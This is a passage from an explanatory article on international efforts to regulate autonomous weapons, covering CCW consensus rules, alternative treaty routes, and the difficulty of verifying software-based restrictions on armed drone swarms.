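The ban would not stop the forty aircraft, because their target profile describes a launcher and stays the same whether or not a crew is inside. The proposed wording should also allow software that recognises people in order to hold fire, since a person's presence would then prevent the strike rather than trigger it.

### Consensus and the routes around it

The CCW works by consensus, so it adopts a decision only if no member objects. Any text it adopts therefore has at least the formal support of the main military powers, but the least willing member determines how strong that text is. According to Antena 3, the CCW has adopted no new law to regulate weapons for 30 years, though a 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Disagreements over procedure can also block its work. In November, they kept members from reviewing how states were applying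 the existing protocols, and an Egyptian delegate shouted at the president after the conference shut several non-member states out of the talks.

Willing states can negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Such treaties can still affect states that don't join, for example if their allies refuse to host the weapon or their suppliers stop making it. But several European countries have recently withdrawn from the mine ban in response to the threat from Russia, which shows that this influence has limits. In den Bosch described a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons as a risk if the CCW failed.

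The General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. The Assembly adopted the same text by vote less than a week later. It has so far ordered only talks on autonomous weapons. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes a resolution of 2 December 2024 that set up consultations in New York. According to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, 166 states voted for it, but opponents of talks outside the CCW limited the consultations to two days. Some governments worry that parallel talks would produce competing rules, and India, which chaired the CCW's group of experts in 2017, prefers to keep the talks in the CCW.

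A treaty from any of these routes would bind only the states that join it, so whether it applied to the forty aircraft would depend on which state owns them. If Russia and the United States stayed out of a strict treaty, their swarms would remain under existing law. A weak treaty that both joined might add little to that law.

### Checking a rule about software

A treaty would also need a way to check whether states comply, which is difficult when autonomy lies in software. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement by the American delegation to the experts, gives the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military calls the missile semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank, but autonomous if he sends it to circle over an area and choose a tank for itself. An inspector who took the missile apart would find the same sensor, computer and warhead in both cases.

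One setting could determine whether the forty aircraft go home or attack when the link fails. Suppose a state has 1,000 such aircraft and has loaded a forbidden version of the software on 50. Inspectors who examine 40 at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. That would be useful for warheads, which a state can't rebuild overnight. But a state can load permitted software the day before an inspection and replace it the day after.

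Inspectors could ask to read the code, but few governments would agree, because an enemy who knew it could find ways to jam or deceive the aircraft. Türkiye recorded that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors could instead compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with one that the state had declared earlier. This would reveal a change without exposing the code, but only on the aircraft they examined and on the day they examined it. If the software includes a learned policy, even full access might not show inspectors when the aircraft would attack.

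The Geneva Centre for Security Policy urged states to consider how they would verify compliance with any definition of human control they agreed on (GCSP (2024)). Verification would be easier if states chose rules that can be checked against physical evidence. A limit on how many aircraft in a group are armed is easier to check than a limit on how many times the group may attack, because inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can check settings. A rule that every armed drone must carry a working radio receiver could be checked by examining wreckage. The drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia would have broken that rule because they had no antennas.

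A swarm's behaviour in combat also gives some evidence of whether a person is choosing its targets. If it keeps switching to new targets while its link is jammed, probably no one is, although a relay aircraft or a fibre-optic cable could still connect it to an operator. States could agree to open their strike logs to independent investigators after a suspicious attack, though a government at war might refuse.
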